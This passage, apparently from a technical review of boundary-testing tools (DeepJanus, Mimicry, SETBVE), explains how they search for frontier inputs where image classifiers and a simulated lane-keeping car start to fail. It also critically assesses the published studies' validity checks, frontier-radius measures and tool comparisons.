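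The threshold determines how fine-grained the frontier is. Suppose the search finds five frontier pairs at positions 0, 20, 45, 60 and 100 along a stretch of frontier, and the two members of each pair are 6, 4, 5, 3 and 8 apart, respectively.

| Threshold | Pair at 0 | Pair at 20 | Pair at 45 | Pair at 60 | Pair at 100 | Final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | enters | enters | enters | enters | enters | 0, 20, 45, 60, 100 |
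| 35 | enters | replaces 0 | rejected | enters | enters | 20, 60, 100 |
| 70 | enters | replaces 0 | rejected | replaces 20 | rejected | 60 |

A low threshold keeps more detail but lets the archive fill with near-duplicates from whichever area is easiest to reach. A high threshold keeps only a few pairs and can leave out whole stretches of the frontier. With the threshold at 70, the tester would never learn that the car also fails near 0 and 100. Riccio and Tonella recommend measuring the smallest distance within a random set of diverse inputs, starting with a threshold above that distance, and adjusting the threshold according to the size of the archive. For scale, the roads at the frontier of their better-trained car were on average about 56 away from a straight road.

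The rule doesn't guarantee that pairs in the archive are at least $t_a$ apart. If the archive holds pairs at 0 and 40 and the threshold is 35, a tighter pair at 18 replaces the one at 0, leaving two pairs that are 22 apart. This is mostly harmless. A more serious problem is that the rule doesn't limit the distance between the members of a pair. A pair far from all others enters the archive however different its two roads are, and it stays until a tighter one turns up nearby, which may never happen in a poorly explored area.

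A tester can narrow a loose pair afterwards. If its two roads differ in the positions of their control points, the tester simulates the road halfway between them. Whether the car passes or fails, the new road forms a pair half as wide with the old road that had the opposite outcome. Five such steps shrink the gap to about a thirtieth of its original size, provided that the roads in between are valid.

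### Restarts from unused seeds

Sparseness doesn't always free a stuck search, so DeepJanus also replaces part of the population with new pairs. Riccio and Tonella give different rules for this in the published paper and the preprint. In the published paper, DeepJanus replaces all pairs descended from seeds that already have a pair in the archive with new pairs from seeds that have none. The restarts end when every seed has produced a result. In the preprint, DeepJanus replaces only a few of the most dominated pairs, at most 10 for digits and 2 for driving. It starts with unused seeds, then picks seeds at random once all of them have produced a result.

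The published rule gives every seed a chance, which should help with coverage, but it could go wrong if one seed never leads to the frontier. Suppose eleven of the twelve roads have led there and the last is almost straight, so small changes to it never make the car fail. Read literally, the rule would keep replacing descendants of the eleven successful roads with new pairs from the straight one, and much of the remaining budget would go to a road that may never produce a frontier pair. The preprint's rule would give that road at most two new pairs per generation. Anyone who reruns the tool should check which rule their copy follows.

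### Settings and cost

Riccio and Tonella arrived at their settings in a few preliminary runs.

| Setting | Digits | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Population size | 100 | 12 |
| Generations | 4000 | 100 |
| Size of a mutation | 0.01 to 0.6 | 1 to 6 |
| Archive threshold $t_a$ | 4 | 35 |
| Weight $k$ of the distance within a pair | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The settings for driving are much smaller because every new road needs a simulation. Each generation has 12 children with one new road each, so if the tool reuses the scores of unchanged roads, it runs 12 simulations per generation and 1,200 for the whole run. The seeds and their first mutated copies add at least 24. Restarts add up to 12 per generation under the published rule, so the total would be between 1,200 and 2,500. The published pseudocode could also mean that the tool simulates both members of every parent and child in each generation, which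 would take 48 simulations per generation and about 4,800 overall.

At the maximum speed of 15 miles per hour, the car takes about 34 seconds to drive a seed road of roughly 225 metres, so a run of 1,200 simulations would take about 11 hours. In practice it probably takes longer. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) used the same simulator and reports several minutes per driving simulation. At three minutes each, one run would take 60 hours, and the full experiment, with ten runs for each of two cars, would take 50 days on one machine. The digit search creates 400,000 new images, over 300 times as many tests, but the network needs only milliseconds for each.

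The number of simulations limits how well the search can explore. With 1,200 simulations and twelve seeds, each seed gets about 100 mutations. These are spread over ten control points, so each point moves about ten times, in random directions. This is very little for a space with about twenty dimensions.

It also leaves little room for tuning. *TESTNAV* (2026) uses NSGA-II to search for combinations of input perturbations that lower a model's performance, and chooses the population size by trying 20, 50, 80 and 110. Larger populations preserve more diversity but use more of the budget in each generation. Trying four population sizes for the car would take four complete driving searches, and more if the tester repeated each one to average out random variation.

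### Where the search goes wrong

The archive may be too small to outline the frontier. Riccio and Tonella report 142 frontier roads for their better-trained car and 229 for the worse one. If these counts cover all ten runs, a single run found about 14 and 23. When Zohdinasab and colleagues gave DeepJanus ten hours per run on a similar car, it found 5.2 failures on average, while their own tool found at least 140. The comparison is somewhat unfair because DeepJanus discards near-duplicates on purpose. But five failures are too few to show a tester where a car can be trusted. The tester would need to lower the threshold for near-duplicates, run the search for longer, or merge the archives of several runs.

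The pairs may also crowd into one area despite the sparseness term. Zohdinasab and colleagues placed the failures on a grid of road features, such as the number of turns and the radius of the sharpest bend. DeepJanus's failures were significantly less spread out than those of the group's own tool for four of the five combinations of features they tried, probably because the two tools measure variety differently. Two roads with the same number of turns and the same sharpest bend can be far apart in DeepJanus's edit distance if the turns come in a different order, yet still fall into the same cell. The comparison therefore favours the group's tool, which was built to fill the grid. Still, a set of roads can be diverse by one measure and repetitive by another, so the distance should reflect the differences that the tester cares about.

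Mutation can fail on difficult inputs. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) ran DeepJanus on several image sets. The time for 15,000 iterations rose from about 4 seconds for handwritten digits to 105 seconds for photographed house numbers, and it varied greatly between runs. The mutations work only on certain patterns in an image's vector curves, and when an image lacks them, DeepJanus keeps repeating the mutation without success.

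In the same experiment, some images drifted away from the frontier they were supposed to mark. For a "5" at the frontier, "5" should still be one of the network's two most likely answers, but the original class was missing from the top two for 2% of the handwritten digits and 28% of the house numbers. The fixed value of -1 probably contributes to this, because an image just beyond the frontier gets the same value as one far beyond it.

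The choice of seeds is harder to correct, because the archive doesn't show that part of the space is missing. The toy car fails in a small pocket of gentle bends. If all twelve seeds are twisty roads, moving a control point a few metres will usually push the car into the large region of sharp bends first, and the search will report that part of the frontier in detail. The novelty term rewards pairs for being far from the archive, but it doesn't indicate that there are failures among the gentle bends. Using new random seeds for every run, as Riccio and Tonella do, helps a little. It would be better to choose seeds deliberately, so that some have gentle bends, some have sharp ones, and some have many turns.

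Finding seeds also takes many runs when the controller is weak. OpenVLA fails on 95% of random scenes, so a tester would need about 240 runs to collect twelve passing seeds, and those would probably leave most of the space unrepresented.

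## Judging a controller by the validity and size of its frontier

The search produces an archive of pairs, which the tester must then use to judge the controller. In 2020 Riccio and Tonella proposed counting how many frontier inputs lie inside the validity domain and measuring how far the frontier lies from an easy input. To test these measures, they trained a good and a poor version of both the digit classifier and the lane-keeping car, and ran DeepJanus on all four.

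The two classifiers have the same design and training images. They differ only in the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network's weights. The good one classifies 99.11% of unseen test digits correctly and the poor one 84.34%.

The poor car was trained on a single road shaped like a sine wave, while the good car's training set included 30 varied types of road. The sine road follows $y = 10\sin(x/10)$ in metres, so its tightest bends have a radius of 10 metres, which is tighter than the design guidelines recommend at the car's speed. The poor car's training therefore included sharp bends but hardly any variety.

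### Frontier digits judged by people

A handwritten digit lies inside the validity domain if a person can still read it. Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on each classifier once per digit and kept the misclassified member of each pair. They sorted each digit's images by distance from a clean computer-font version of the digit, split them into nine equal groups and drew one image from each group. This gave 90 images per classifier, ranging from nearly normal to heavily deformed.

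Twenty crowdworkers each judged nine of these images, plus one trivial digit as an attention check. They named the digit, from 0 to 9, and rated their confidence from -2 (not at all confident) to +2 (very confident). Each image had one judge, and it counted as valid if that judge named the digit DeepJanus had started from.

| | Good classifier | Poor classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Valid frontier digits | 69 of 90 (77%) | 82 of 90 (91%) |
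| Mean confidence, valid digits | 0.46 | 1.52 |
| Mean confidence, invalid digits | -0.10 | -0.88 |

The difference in validity is statistically significant (p = 0.014) and in the expected direction. But a system passes the quality check only if its whole frontier lies outside the validity domain, and the good classifier fails by a wide margin because more than three quarters of its frontier digits lie inside.

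Riccio and Tonella reply that the good classifier's valid digits are challenging even for people. The confidence ratings partly support this, since their mean of 0.46 falls between "borderline" and "quite confident". But their standard deviation is 1.26, and on a five-point scale that mean and spread are possible only if the workers were quite or very confident about at least a third of the 69 digits. So the search found at least about two dozen digits that a person read correctly and confidently but the good classifier got wrong.

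This is unsurprising, since an accuracy of 99.11% on the 10,000 test images means 89 errors on real handwriting, most of it presumably legible. A classifier fails the strict check if it misreads even one legible digit, and ordinary testing can show that without a frontier search. The check is more useful as a graded measure, where a smaller valid share is better.

Even then, the 77% doesn't measure how often the classifier will misread a digit in use, because DeepJanus looks for failures and keeps only those that differ from one another.

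### Frontier roads judged by a design rule

Riccio and Tonella checked the validity of roads without human judges. For each frontier road where the car left its lane, they measured the radius of the tightest bend and counted the road as valid if that radius met the guidelines' 47-foot minimum for the car's speed.

| | Good car | Poor car |
|---|---|---|
| Valid frontier roads | 1 of 142 (0.7%) | 56 of 229 (24%) |
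| Mean radius of the tightest bend, valid roads | 47.4 ft | 49.3 ft |
| Mean radius of the tightest bend, invalid roads | 37.4 ft | 40.4 ft |

Both cars fail the check, but the good car fails on only one valid road. That road's tightest bend is just 0.371 feet (11 centimetres) wider than the minimum, too small a margin for an engineer to reject the car. The poor car fails on many more valid roads. Most of them are only just valid, with tightest bends about two feet wider than the minimum on average. The car's training road had sharper bends than these, so the failures probably come from the lack of variety in its training.

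However, the rule uses the tightest bend anywhere on the road, not the bend where the car left its lane. Suppose a car holds a 40-foot bend and then drifts off on a gentle one. The road counts as invalid because of the first bend, so the tally omits the alarming failure on the second. The good car's 141 invalid roads could therefore include a pocket of failures on gentle bends like the toy car's. Recording the radius where the car left its lane would show whether they do, and the simulator already has the data.

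A similar doubt applies to the seeds, because nothing required them to meet the 47-foot rule. With control points 25 metres apart, a turn of about 80 degrees at one point breaks the rule if the bend is roughly circular. Some seeds may therefore have been outside the validity domain, especially for the good car, which can handle harder roads. Finding only one valid road in 142 is good evidence that sharpening the bends of already twisty roads rarely makes the good car fail on a valid road, but weaker evidence that the car has no failures on valid roads. A tester could fix this by starting the search only from valid roads.

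### The size of the frontier

To measure size, Riccio and Tonella chose a reference input $\Omega$ that any working system should handle. For digits it was the computer-font version of the digit, and for driving it was a straight road. The radius of a set $S$ of frontier inputs is their average distance from the reference:

$$\mathrm{radius}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{m \in S} d(m, \Omega)$$

The inner radius uses the passing member of each pair and the outer radius uses the failing one. A larger radius should mean that the system tolerates bigger departures from the easy case. The table gives averages over ten runs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equal, and Riccio and Tonella use the usual threshold of 0.05.

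| | Good version | Poor version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, inner radius | 10.58 | 10.28 | 0.0003 |
| Digits, outer radius | 10.60 | 10.33 | 0.0006 |
| Driving, inner radius | 55.97 | 52.85 | 0.018 |
| Driving, outer radius | 57.24 | 55.57 | 0.093 |
| Digits, images from DLFuzz | 9.89 | 9.98 | 0.385 |

The study describes the poor car's radius as significantly smaller for both the inner and the outer frontier, but only the inner difference meets the study's own threshold. The real frontier lies somewhere between the two members of each pair, so the good car's radius is larger by roughly 0.4 to 4.4, and the values for a single car vary by about 2 from run to run. The good car probably has the larger radius, but with ten runs per car, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

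The difference in outer radius between the two digit classifiers is statistically solid but small. The poor classifier makes nearly 18 times as many errors on the test set, yet its outer radius is less than 3% smaller, probably because ordinary handwriting is already far from a computer font. DLFuzz changed the same seeds only slightly, and its images lie about 9.9 from the reference, so the seeds themselves are probably nearly that far away. If so, DeepJanus moved its images outwards by only about 0.7 for the good classifier and 0.35 for the poor one. This rough estimate suggests that the good classifier tolerates about twice as much change, a difference that barely appears in the radius. Measuring each image's distance from its own seed would show this directly.

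The comparison with DLFuzz also supports less than Riccio and Tonella claim. They conclude from DeepJanus's larger radius that it explores the frontier more thoroughly. The larger radius shows that DeepJanus finds images further from the reference, but those images could still be clustered in one part of the frontier, and coverage depends on how far the images are from one another.

The average can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose one car's four frontier roads all lie at distance 50 from the straight road, and another car's lie at 5, 65, 65 and 65. Both cars have a radius of 50, but the second fails on an almost straight road. A tester should at least report the smallest distance next to the average. For the same reason, the radius is no substitute for the volume of the region that the controller handles, although Riccio and Tonella use it to compare the volumes of frontiers.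 Estimating that volume takes different methods.

Finally, any weakness in the distance also affects the radius. The simple edit distance from the earlier example adds one for each degree of turning. A road with five gentle turns of 10 degrees and a road with a single 50-degree bend are therefore both 50 from the straight road, though failing on the first is much worse. Riccio and Tonella reached the same conclusions with each of the other reference inputs they tried, which is reassuring about $\Omega$, but they didn't report trying other distances.

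People can also compare two frontiers directly. Riccio and Tonella showed crowdworkers one input from each version's outer frontier and asked which digit was easier to read, or which road was easier to drive. Two people judged each pair.

| | Both chose the poor version's input | Both chose the good version's input | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77 | 4 | 19 |
| Roads | 79 | 9 | 12 |

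The reported success rates of 95% and 89% exclude pairs on which the two people disagreed. Across all pairs, both people picked the poor version's input in 77% and 79%. The counts add up to 100 per system, but ten surveys with nine real questions each make 90, so the counts may include the attention checks. Removing ten easy answers from the first column would lower the rates by only about one percentage point.

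So people can tell a good system from a poor one by looking at its frontier, but the two systems compared were easy to tell apart. Test accuracy already separates a 99% classifier from an 84% one with little effort, and the study doesn't show whether the frontier could separate two classifiers that both score 99%. The method is more useful for the car, because a score on stored images doesn't show whether the car will stay in its lane.

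### Later judgements by people

The 2020 study counted a digit as invalid whenever its judge named the wrong digit. In their 2022 comparison of test generators, Riccio and Tonella counted a digit as valid if people could confidently read it as *any* digit, and separately checked whether it was still the original digit (label preservation).

The classifier is not at fault when a digit has become illegible or changed into another digit, so the 2020 count of 69 is a good enough count of real errors. But the two cases need to be handled differently. If the digit is illegible, the tester should restrict the mutations. If it has become a "9", the classifier may be right, and the pair may mark a place where the correct answer changes, as it does between "99.9 kB" and "100.0 kB". The 2022 definition also requires confidence, which the 2020 count ignored, so some of the 69 would no longer qualify.

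Two later studies put DeepJanus digits in front of people again. Both tested different classifiers from the 2020 one.

| Study | Images | Judges | Still read as the original digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella, 2020 | 90, all ten digits | one per image, who had to choose a digit | 77% |
| Riccio and Tonella, 2022 | 100, fives only | two per image, counted only if they agreed | 93% |
| *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* | 10, all ten digits | about 20 people, who could choose several digits | 69% |

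The figures range from 69% to 93%, a wider gap than the 14 points between the good and the poor classifier in 2020. Validity shares are therefore comparable only when the judges, the questions and the sampling were the same. The last figure, from *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, is based on only ten images, so it deserves the least weight. Still, in all three studies people could read most of the frontier digits as the original, so the good classifier still fails the strict check.

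### Automatic validity checks

Asking people to judge an archive of thousands of images is expensive, so testers have tried to automate the judgement. One common tool, SelfOracle, uses a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The network trains on the same images as the system under test, so it rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle fits a curve to the rebuilding errors on the training images and sets a limit that only a chosen share of them would exceed, which was 0.01% in the 2022 comparison. Any image whose error exceeds the limit counts as invalid.

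Riccio and Tonella tested SelfOracle and a similar validator, DAIV, against their human judges and found agreement on 78% of images. The disagreements are instructive:

- SelfOracle accepted only 1% of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, although people recognised a house number in 61%.
- Sinvad, another generator, alters the internal code of an image-generating network. Both validators accepted all its house numbers and people recognised 90%, but only 9% of the recognised ones still showed the original digit.

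These validators check whether an image resembles the training data, not what it shows. SelfOracle accepted all of DeepJanus's handwritten digits in 2022, so if it had replaced the crowdworkers in 2020, it would probably have passed nearly all the digits from both classifiers and removed the difference between 69 and 82.

Later studies have used both automated validators and human judges. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) uses SelfOracle to check corner cases and cites its agreement with people. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) rejects such validators because they overlook label preservation, and recruited 364 people instead. Human judges are clearly better for frontier inputs, where the dispute is over whether the label has changed.

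*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines automatic validation with human judgement. The tool compares an altered image with its original using 13 similarity measures, and a small classifier learns from labelled examples which alterations are acceptable. When the classifier is unsure, a person decides, and the classifier retrains on the answer. On about 6,500 pictures of power-line equipment with artificial rain, fog and snow, the tool reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the images, and 99% when they labelled 43%. To reach the same accuracies on a set of small photographs, people had to label 48.8% and 82.1%. With equal labelling effort, the tool was clearly more accurate than a validator of SelfOracle's type.

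This design suits DeepJanus because each frontier image can be compared with the seed it descends from. It would probably save less, though, because frontier digits are deliberately ambiguous and the classifier would refer more of them to people. The 180 images in the 2020 study would hardly justify setting it up.

Roads and traffic scenes need something else, because a design rule covers only what its designers thought of. The 47-foot rule, for example, doesn't cover whether the rendered image looks real. That mattered little in 2020, since the car had learned to drive in the same simulator. But *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) ran DeepJanus with a low-fidelity simulator on a network that picks out cars in images, and concluded that many of the test images were unrealistic and that this made errors more likely. A car trained on real roads could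 leave its lane on a simulated road that meets the design rule because the grass looks unrealistic.

Language models might judge a whole scenario from a written description. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism* (Wu, Lu and Arrieta, 2025) presents a benchmark that alters driving scenarios and asks a model whether each altered version is realistic. Models differed in how robust their judgements were. Language models can also answer the same question differently when asked again, so *XMutant* (2025) asked ChatGPT five times whether each altered film review still made sense and averaged the answers.

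Inconsistent answers are a particular problem for frontier pairs, because the two scenarios in a pair are nearly identical. A judge whose verdict changes after a tiny change in the scenario may place one member of a pair inside the validity domain and the other outside. The mapped frontier would then reflect where the judge's verdict changes as well as where the controller starts to fail. A tester can catch this with little extra work by having the judge assess both members of every pair and having a person review any pair with differing verdicts.

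## Finding frontier pairs with generative models and grid archives

DeepJanus needs a hand-built model of the input, which works badly for photographs, and its archive doesn't show which regions it has missed. Of two later tools, Mimicry learns its input model from example images, and SETBVE sorts pairs into a grid, which makes the gaps visible.

### Mixing two images in a generator

Mimicry has two versions that work rather differently. *Deep Learning System Boundary Testing through Latent Space Style Mixing*, by Abdellatif, Chen and colleagues, describes the 2024 version, and *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* describes a reworked one from 2025. Both use StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator learns to produce more realistic images by training against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones.

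StyleGAN starts from random numbers and a class label, such as "5". A small network converts them into a latent code, which is a list of numbers, and a larger network generates the image from that code. The code enters the larger network at several layers, which control different scales of the image. With eight layers, the first three set the overall shape, the next four set finer structure and texture, and the last mostly sets the colours.

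Mimicry's latent code does the same job as DeepJanus's control points, but nobody has to decide in advance what the numbers mean, so Mimicry can handle colour photographs. However, testers can't interpret a latent code, whereas they can see which bend a control point moves.

Mimicry generates images of the class under test until the classifier labels one correctly, then takes the class with the second-highest confidence as the target. In an example from Abdellatif and colleagues, a classifier has a confidence of 0.4 in "5" and 0.2 in "6", so Mimicry generates a "6" and mixes the latent codes of the two images. The border with "6" is probably the nearest, so this should waste fewer attempts than random mutation.

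The 2024 version mixes by swapping whole layers. It might replace layer 3 of the "5" with layer 3 of the "6" and redraw the image. It never swaps the three shape layers, because doing so tends to change the digit itself, and it tries eight combinations of the other five. The 2025 version blends the codes instead, with a separate weight $\kappa_n$ for each layer $n$:

$$w'_n = \kappa_n\, w_{0,n} + (1-\kappa_n)\, w_{g,n}$$

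Here $w_0$ is the code of the original image and $w_g$ is the code of the target image. A weight of 1 keeps the original layer, a weight of 0 replaces it with the target's, and a weight of 0.9 makes a small change that swapping whole layers could not make. The blend includes the shape layers.

### The objective and the stopping rule

The 2024 version stops as soon as it finds a mixed image that the classifier gets wrong and that is close enough to the original. The structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure, must be above 0.95. The Euclidean norm of the pixel difference must also be less than 1.2 times the norm of the original image. An entirely black image would satisfy this pixel limit as printed, so closeness depends almost entirely on the similarity index. If 100 target images produce no pair within the limits, Mimicry keeps the best pair it has found.

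The 2025 version searches for a tie. If $p_1$ is the classifier's confidence in the original class and $p_2$ its confidence in the rival class, the search minimises

$$\frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{p_1 + p_2}.$$

An image with confidences of 0.4 and 0.2 scores 0.33, and one with 0.48 and 0.46 scores 0.02. One flaw in the formula is that confidences of 0.1 and 0.1 would score a perfect 0 even if a third class had the remaining 0.8. This seems to have been rare, since most of Mimicry's final images were close to an even split between two classes. The rival class can change during the search if another class comes closer.

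A second objective rewards new combinations of weights, much as DeepJanus rewards new roads. It compares only the weights, so it can reward a new combination that produces nearly the same picture as an old one. On small photographs, turning this objective on moved Mimicry's weights towards 0 and 1, so the blends came to resemble the layer swaps of the 2024 version.

The search has a budget of 15,000 classifier predictions per image and no rule for stopping once the two classes are balanced. It produces a single image near a tie, which may fall on either side of the border. To get a frontier pair, a tester has to adjust the weights slightly until the predicted class changes, which takes only a few more predictions.

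### Mimicry against earlier tools

Abdellatif and colleagues ran the 2024 version on 200 starting images from each of several image sets. The classifier was fully confident about half of them and less confident about the rest. Mimicry crossed the border from about 97% of the less certain images and 55% of the certain ones. The table compares its results with those of DeepJanus. The middle column totals the results that met Mimicry's own closeness limits.

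| Image set | Mimicry, all misclassified images | Mimicry, within its closeness limits | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 162 | 109 | 63 |
| Clothing | 176 | 83 | 88 |
| House numbers | 171 | 86 | 31 |

Mimicry's lead is much smaller if only close pairs count, and on clothing it disappears. Almost all the close pairs came from images the classifier was already unsure about. Only three of the 100 clothing images with full confidence led to a close pair, and none of the 100 small photographs did. Mimicry also ran for only 100 iterations and DeepJanus for 1,000, though an iteration is not the same amount of work in the two tools. DeepJanus discards near-duplicates, which lowers its count. Mimicry still has a clear lead on house numbers, as expected, since DeepJanus has trouble drawing them.

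The 2025 comparison allowed every tool the same number of predictions and included Sinvad, which also searches the latent space of a generative network. It measured how far the classifier's output was from an even split between two classes. Mimicry came significantly closer than DeepJanus on all three image sets that both could handle, and the journal version of *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* reports an advantage of up to 25 times over the earlier tools. But Mimicry optimises almost exactly this distance, whereas DeepJanus stops optimising it once a pair straddles the border. On handwritten digits, Mimicry was not significantly closer than Sinvad.

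On photographs, Mimicry's advantage over Sinvad is more convincing. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original class was missing from the classifier's top two answers for 59% of Sinvad's images and 7% of Mimicry's. Mimicry was slower, however. On handwritten digits, a search of 15,000 predictions took Mimicry about 79 seconds, compared with 3 for Sinvad and 4 for DeepJanus.

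The same study also showed people ten images per tool and image set, and asked which classes they recognised.

| | Read as the original class | Read as the target class | Recognised as any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, Mimicry | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| Handwritten digits, DeepJanus | 69% | 9% | 83% |
| House numbers, Mimicry | 24% | 33% | 87% |
| House numbers, DeepJanus | 33% | 8% | 79% |

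Mimicry's images are more often recognisable than DeepJanus's, but on both kinds of digits people were less likely to see the original class in them. A classifier's uncertainty about a "5" that has come to look like a "6" is not a mistake, so DeepJanus's digits would be more useful to a tester looking for mistakes.

In the 2024 version, 95% of the handwritten digits were still readable as the original, compared with 46% in the 2025 version. The studies used different classifiers and judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. A likely cause is that the 2025 version blends the shape layers and does not limit how far an image may move from its original. For a tester who wants frontier pairs, the older version is arguably the better tool.

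### What a controller would need

Both Mimicry studies tested only image classifiers. Adapting the method to a lane-keeping car or a robot arm would require at least three changes.

The generator would have to produce whole scenarios rather than single camera frames, because the car's steering determines what the next frame shows. One option is to train it on lists of scenario parameters and let the simulator draw the frames. This would help little with roads, which about twenty numbers already describe well. It might help with a robot's workspace, where a generator trained on real tables could propose realistic clutter that is tedious to model by hand. The generated scenarios would still have to pass the usual validity checks before simulation.

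The search would also need another way to choose its direction. A classifier's output includes a second most likely class for every image, but a controller's signed score doesn't show which change of scenario would make it fail. A scenario that the controller has already failed is the natural substitute for the target image. If a tester blends the latent codes of a passing and a failing scenario, the path between them must cross the frontier.

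The third change concerns the simulation budget. At three minutes per simulation, 15,000 runs would take a month for a single result. Once a tester has a passing and a failing scenario, halving the path between them ten times, as for DeepJanus's loose pairs, takes half an hour. Halving needs only a pass/fail result, so it also suits grasping tasks that have no good score.

### Sorting pairs into a grid

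AutoBVA, the tool in *Automated black-box boundary value detection*, looks for pairs of inputs with the highest quotient, which is the change in a program's output divided by the change in its input. It therefore returns many similar pairs from wherever the program's behaviour changes most sharply. *SETBVE* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues, 2026), from the same line of research, instead keeps a grid of pairs, an idea from the search method MAP-Elites. Each cell stands for one combination of features and holds only the pair with the highest quotient found for it.

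For a function that returns categories, the grid has four features: the number of inputs in the pair that cause an error (0, 1 or 2), the two categories returned, the total number of characters in the inputs, and how much the inputs vary in length. For other functions, the difference in output length replaces the two categories.

SETBVE uses three components to fill the grid. Akbarova's thesis, *Automated Exploration and Explanation of Software Boundaries* (2026), illustrates them with a function that takes a point's coordinates and returns "inA" or "outside", depending on whether the point lies in a certain region.

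- The sampler draws random pairs, such as (10, 15), which is inside the region, and (10, 1), which is outside. It draws short numbers as often as long ones. This matters because nearly all random 64-bit integers have 17 digits or more, and drawing them uniformly filled no cells at all for functions that expect a date or a person's height.
- The explorer takes a pair from the grid, picks a random point between its two inputs, pairs that point with one of the two and shifts one coordinate a little. In the example, (10, 1) becomes (10, 9). The gap shrinks from 14 to 6, so the quotient more than doubles, and the new pair replaces the old one in its cell.
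- The tracer takes up to 100 of the best pairs, draws a small box around each one and tries to fill the box with 30 new pairs. Its objective adds the quotients of the new pairs to the distances between them. The quotients pull the pairs onto the border, and the distances spread them along it. The new pairs go straight into the results, because most would fall into cells that are already full.

### Results over 30 and 600 seconds

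The journal article reports that, across 30 functions with integer inputs, SETBVE covers up to 90 percentage points more of the grid than AutoBVA. The table shows averages over 20 runs for four functions. Coverage is the share of cells filled, out of those in which at least one tool found a strong pair.

| Function | AutoBVA, 30 s | AutoBVA, 600 s | Sampler only, 30 s | Sampler only, 600 s | Sampler and explorer, 30 s | Sampler and explorer, 600 s |
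|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bytes as text | 57% | 58% | 70% | 91% | 95% | 100% |
| Point inside or outside a circle | 32% | 36% | 52% | 72% | 39% | 58% |
| Body mass index category | 2% | 3% | 48% | 77% | 41% | 80% |
| Calendar date | 1% | 5% | 41% | 80% | 33% | 74% |

AutoBVA gains almost nothing from the extra time because it keeps refining the same kinds of pairs, while SETBVE keeps filling grid cells. The sampler alone often does as well as the full tool or better, so most of the benefit comes from the grid.

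The drawback is that the pairs are looser. After 600 seconds, AutoBVA's pairs averaged at least 95% of the best quotient known for their cell. The sampler alone averaged 98% for the byte function but only 24% for dates. A pair at 24% has inputs about four times as far apart as those of the best known pair, if the outputs of the two pairs differ by similar amounts.

The coverage figures also favour SETBVE, because it fills the same grid used to measure coverage, whereas AutoBVA pursues a different goal. Akbarova concedes that nobody has a list of all the boundaries in these functions, so coverage only compares the tools with one another. In a more concrete test, neither tool found the end of every month in the date function, even though it has only three inputs and everyone knows its rules. SETBVE found the ends of January, April, July and December, which AutoBVA missed, but it missed those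 of March, June and October, which AutoBVA found.

The tracer barely changes the coverage figures because its pairs land in full cells, and there is not yet a measure of how well it traces. The evidence for it is visual, such as plots of the body mass index function where it fills in stretches of the curves that the other components left empty. It works less well for dates because it cannot hold the year fixed while varying the day and month.

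### Choosing between the tools

| | DeepJanus | Mimicry (2025 version) | SETBVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester supplies | a model of the input, passing seeds, a signed score, a distance | labelled images, a generator trained on them, a confidence for every class | ways to vary the inputs, distances for inputs and outputs, features for the grid |
| Runs of the tested system | roughly 1,200 to 2,500 for one driving search | 15,000 per image | as many as fit into the time limit |
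| Result | pairs | single images near a tie | one pair per cell, plus traced pairs |
| Spread of the results | keeps pairs far apart by the chosen distance | depends on the starting classes and their nearest rivals | fills as many cells as possible |

Mimicry is better for a perception network that takes photographs, because each prediction takes little compute and DeepJanus has no workable model of the input. SETBVE suits systems that take a short list of numbers and run in a fraction of a second. Ten minutes is plenty of time to test a date function but allows only about three simulations of the car. DeepJanus remains the natural choice when runs are slow and a good model of the input exists, as with roads.

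None of the three covers the frontier evenly in every sense. On handwritten digits, DeepJanus's images spread over more rival classes than those of the 2025 Mimicry, but the reverse is true on house numbers. Reaching more classes is not always better, because a "7" naturally borders "1" but hardly borders "8". SETBVE spreads its pairs best over the features in its grid, but a single cell may cover a long stretch of border and hold only one pair.

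### Grids of pairs for controllers

Neither SETBVE publication applies a grid of pairs to a controller. Akbarova restricts the thesis to single functions and proposes whole systems as a next step. This should need no fundamental change to the method, although the search space would be much larger. The closest case is a function with 12 inputs from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Akbarova tested it with ABEX, a successor to SETBVE in which language models devise the search strategies, and each run cost a few dollars. But the function is ordinary code that returns one answer per call, while a car makes a chain of decisions.

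A version for controllers could be built from existing parts. DeepHyperion sorts single roads into a grid of road features, and a tester could store a pair in each cell instead. In the toy plot, with speed in steps of 2 m/s up to 30 and radius in steps of 25 metres up to 500, the grid would have 300 cells. The cell for radii of 200 to 225 metres and speeds of 14 to 16 m/s would hold the pair that marks the pocket, the 215-metre bend the car takes and the 200-metre bend on which it fails. If a search started from twisty roads, the grid would show this cell as empty until the search included some gentle bends. An empty cell can mean that the car never fails there or that nobody has tested it there, so the grid should also record the number of runs in each cell. Ten runs per cell would make 3,000 simulations, or about six days at three minutes each.

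A version of SETBVE for controllers should also change the explorer, which pairs the new point with one of the two old inputs at random. Starting from a pass/fail pair, this would often produce two passes or two failures. The tester should instead run the controller on the new point and pair it with the old input that had the opposite outcome.

Tracing would need a method that uses fewer runs, because giving each of 100 pairs its 30 starting neighbours takes 6,000 runs before any of them improve. For two parameters, the tester could follow the border in small steps. From the pair with radii of 26 and 24 metres at 10 m/s, the tester raises the speed to 11 m/s, finds a slightly wider bend that the car still takes, and again narrows the gap between the passing and failing radii. At about five runs per step, going from 5 to 30 m/s would take around 125 runs, or six hours.

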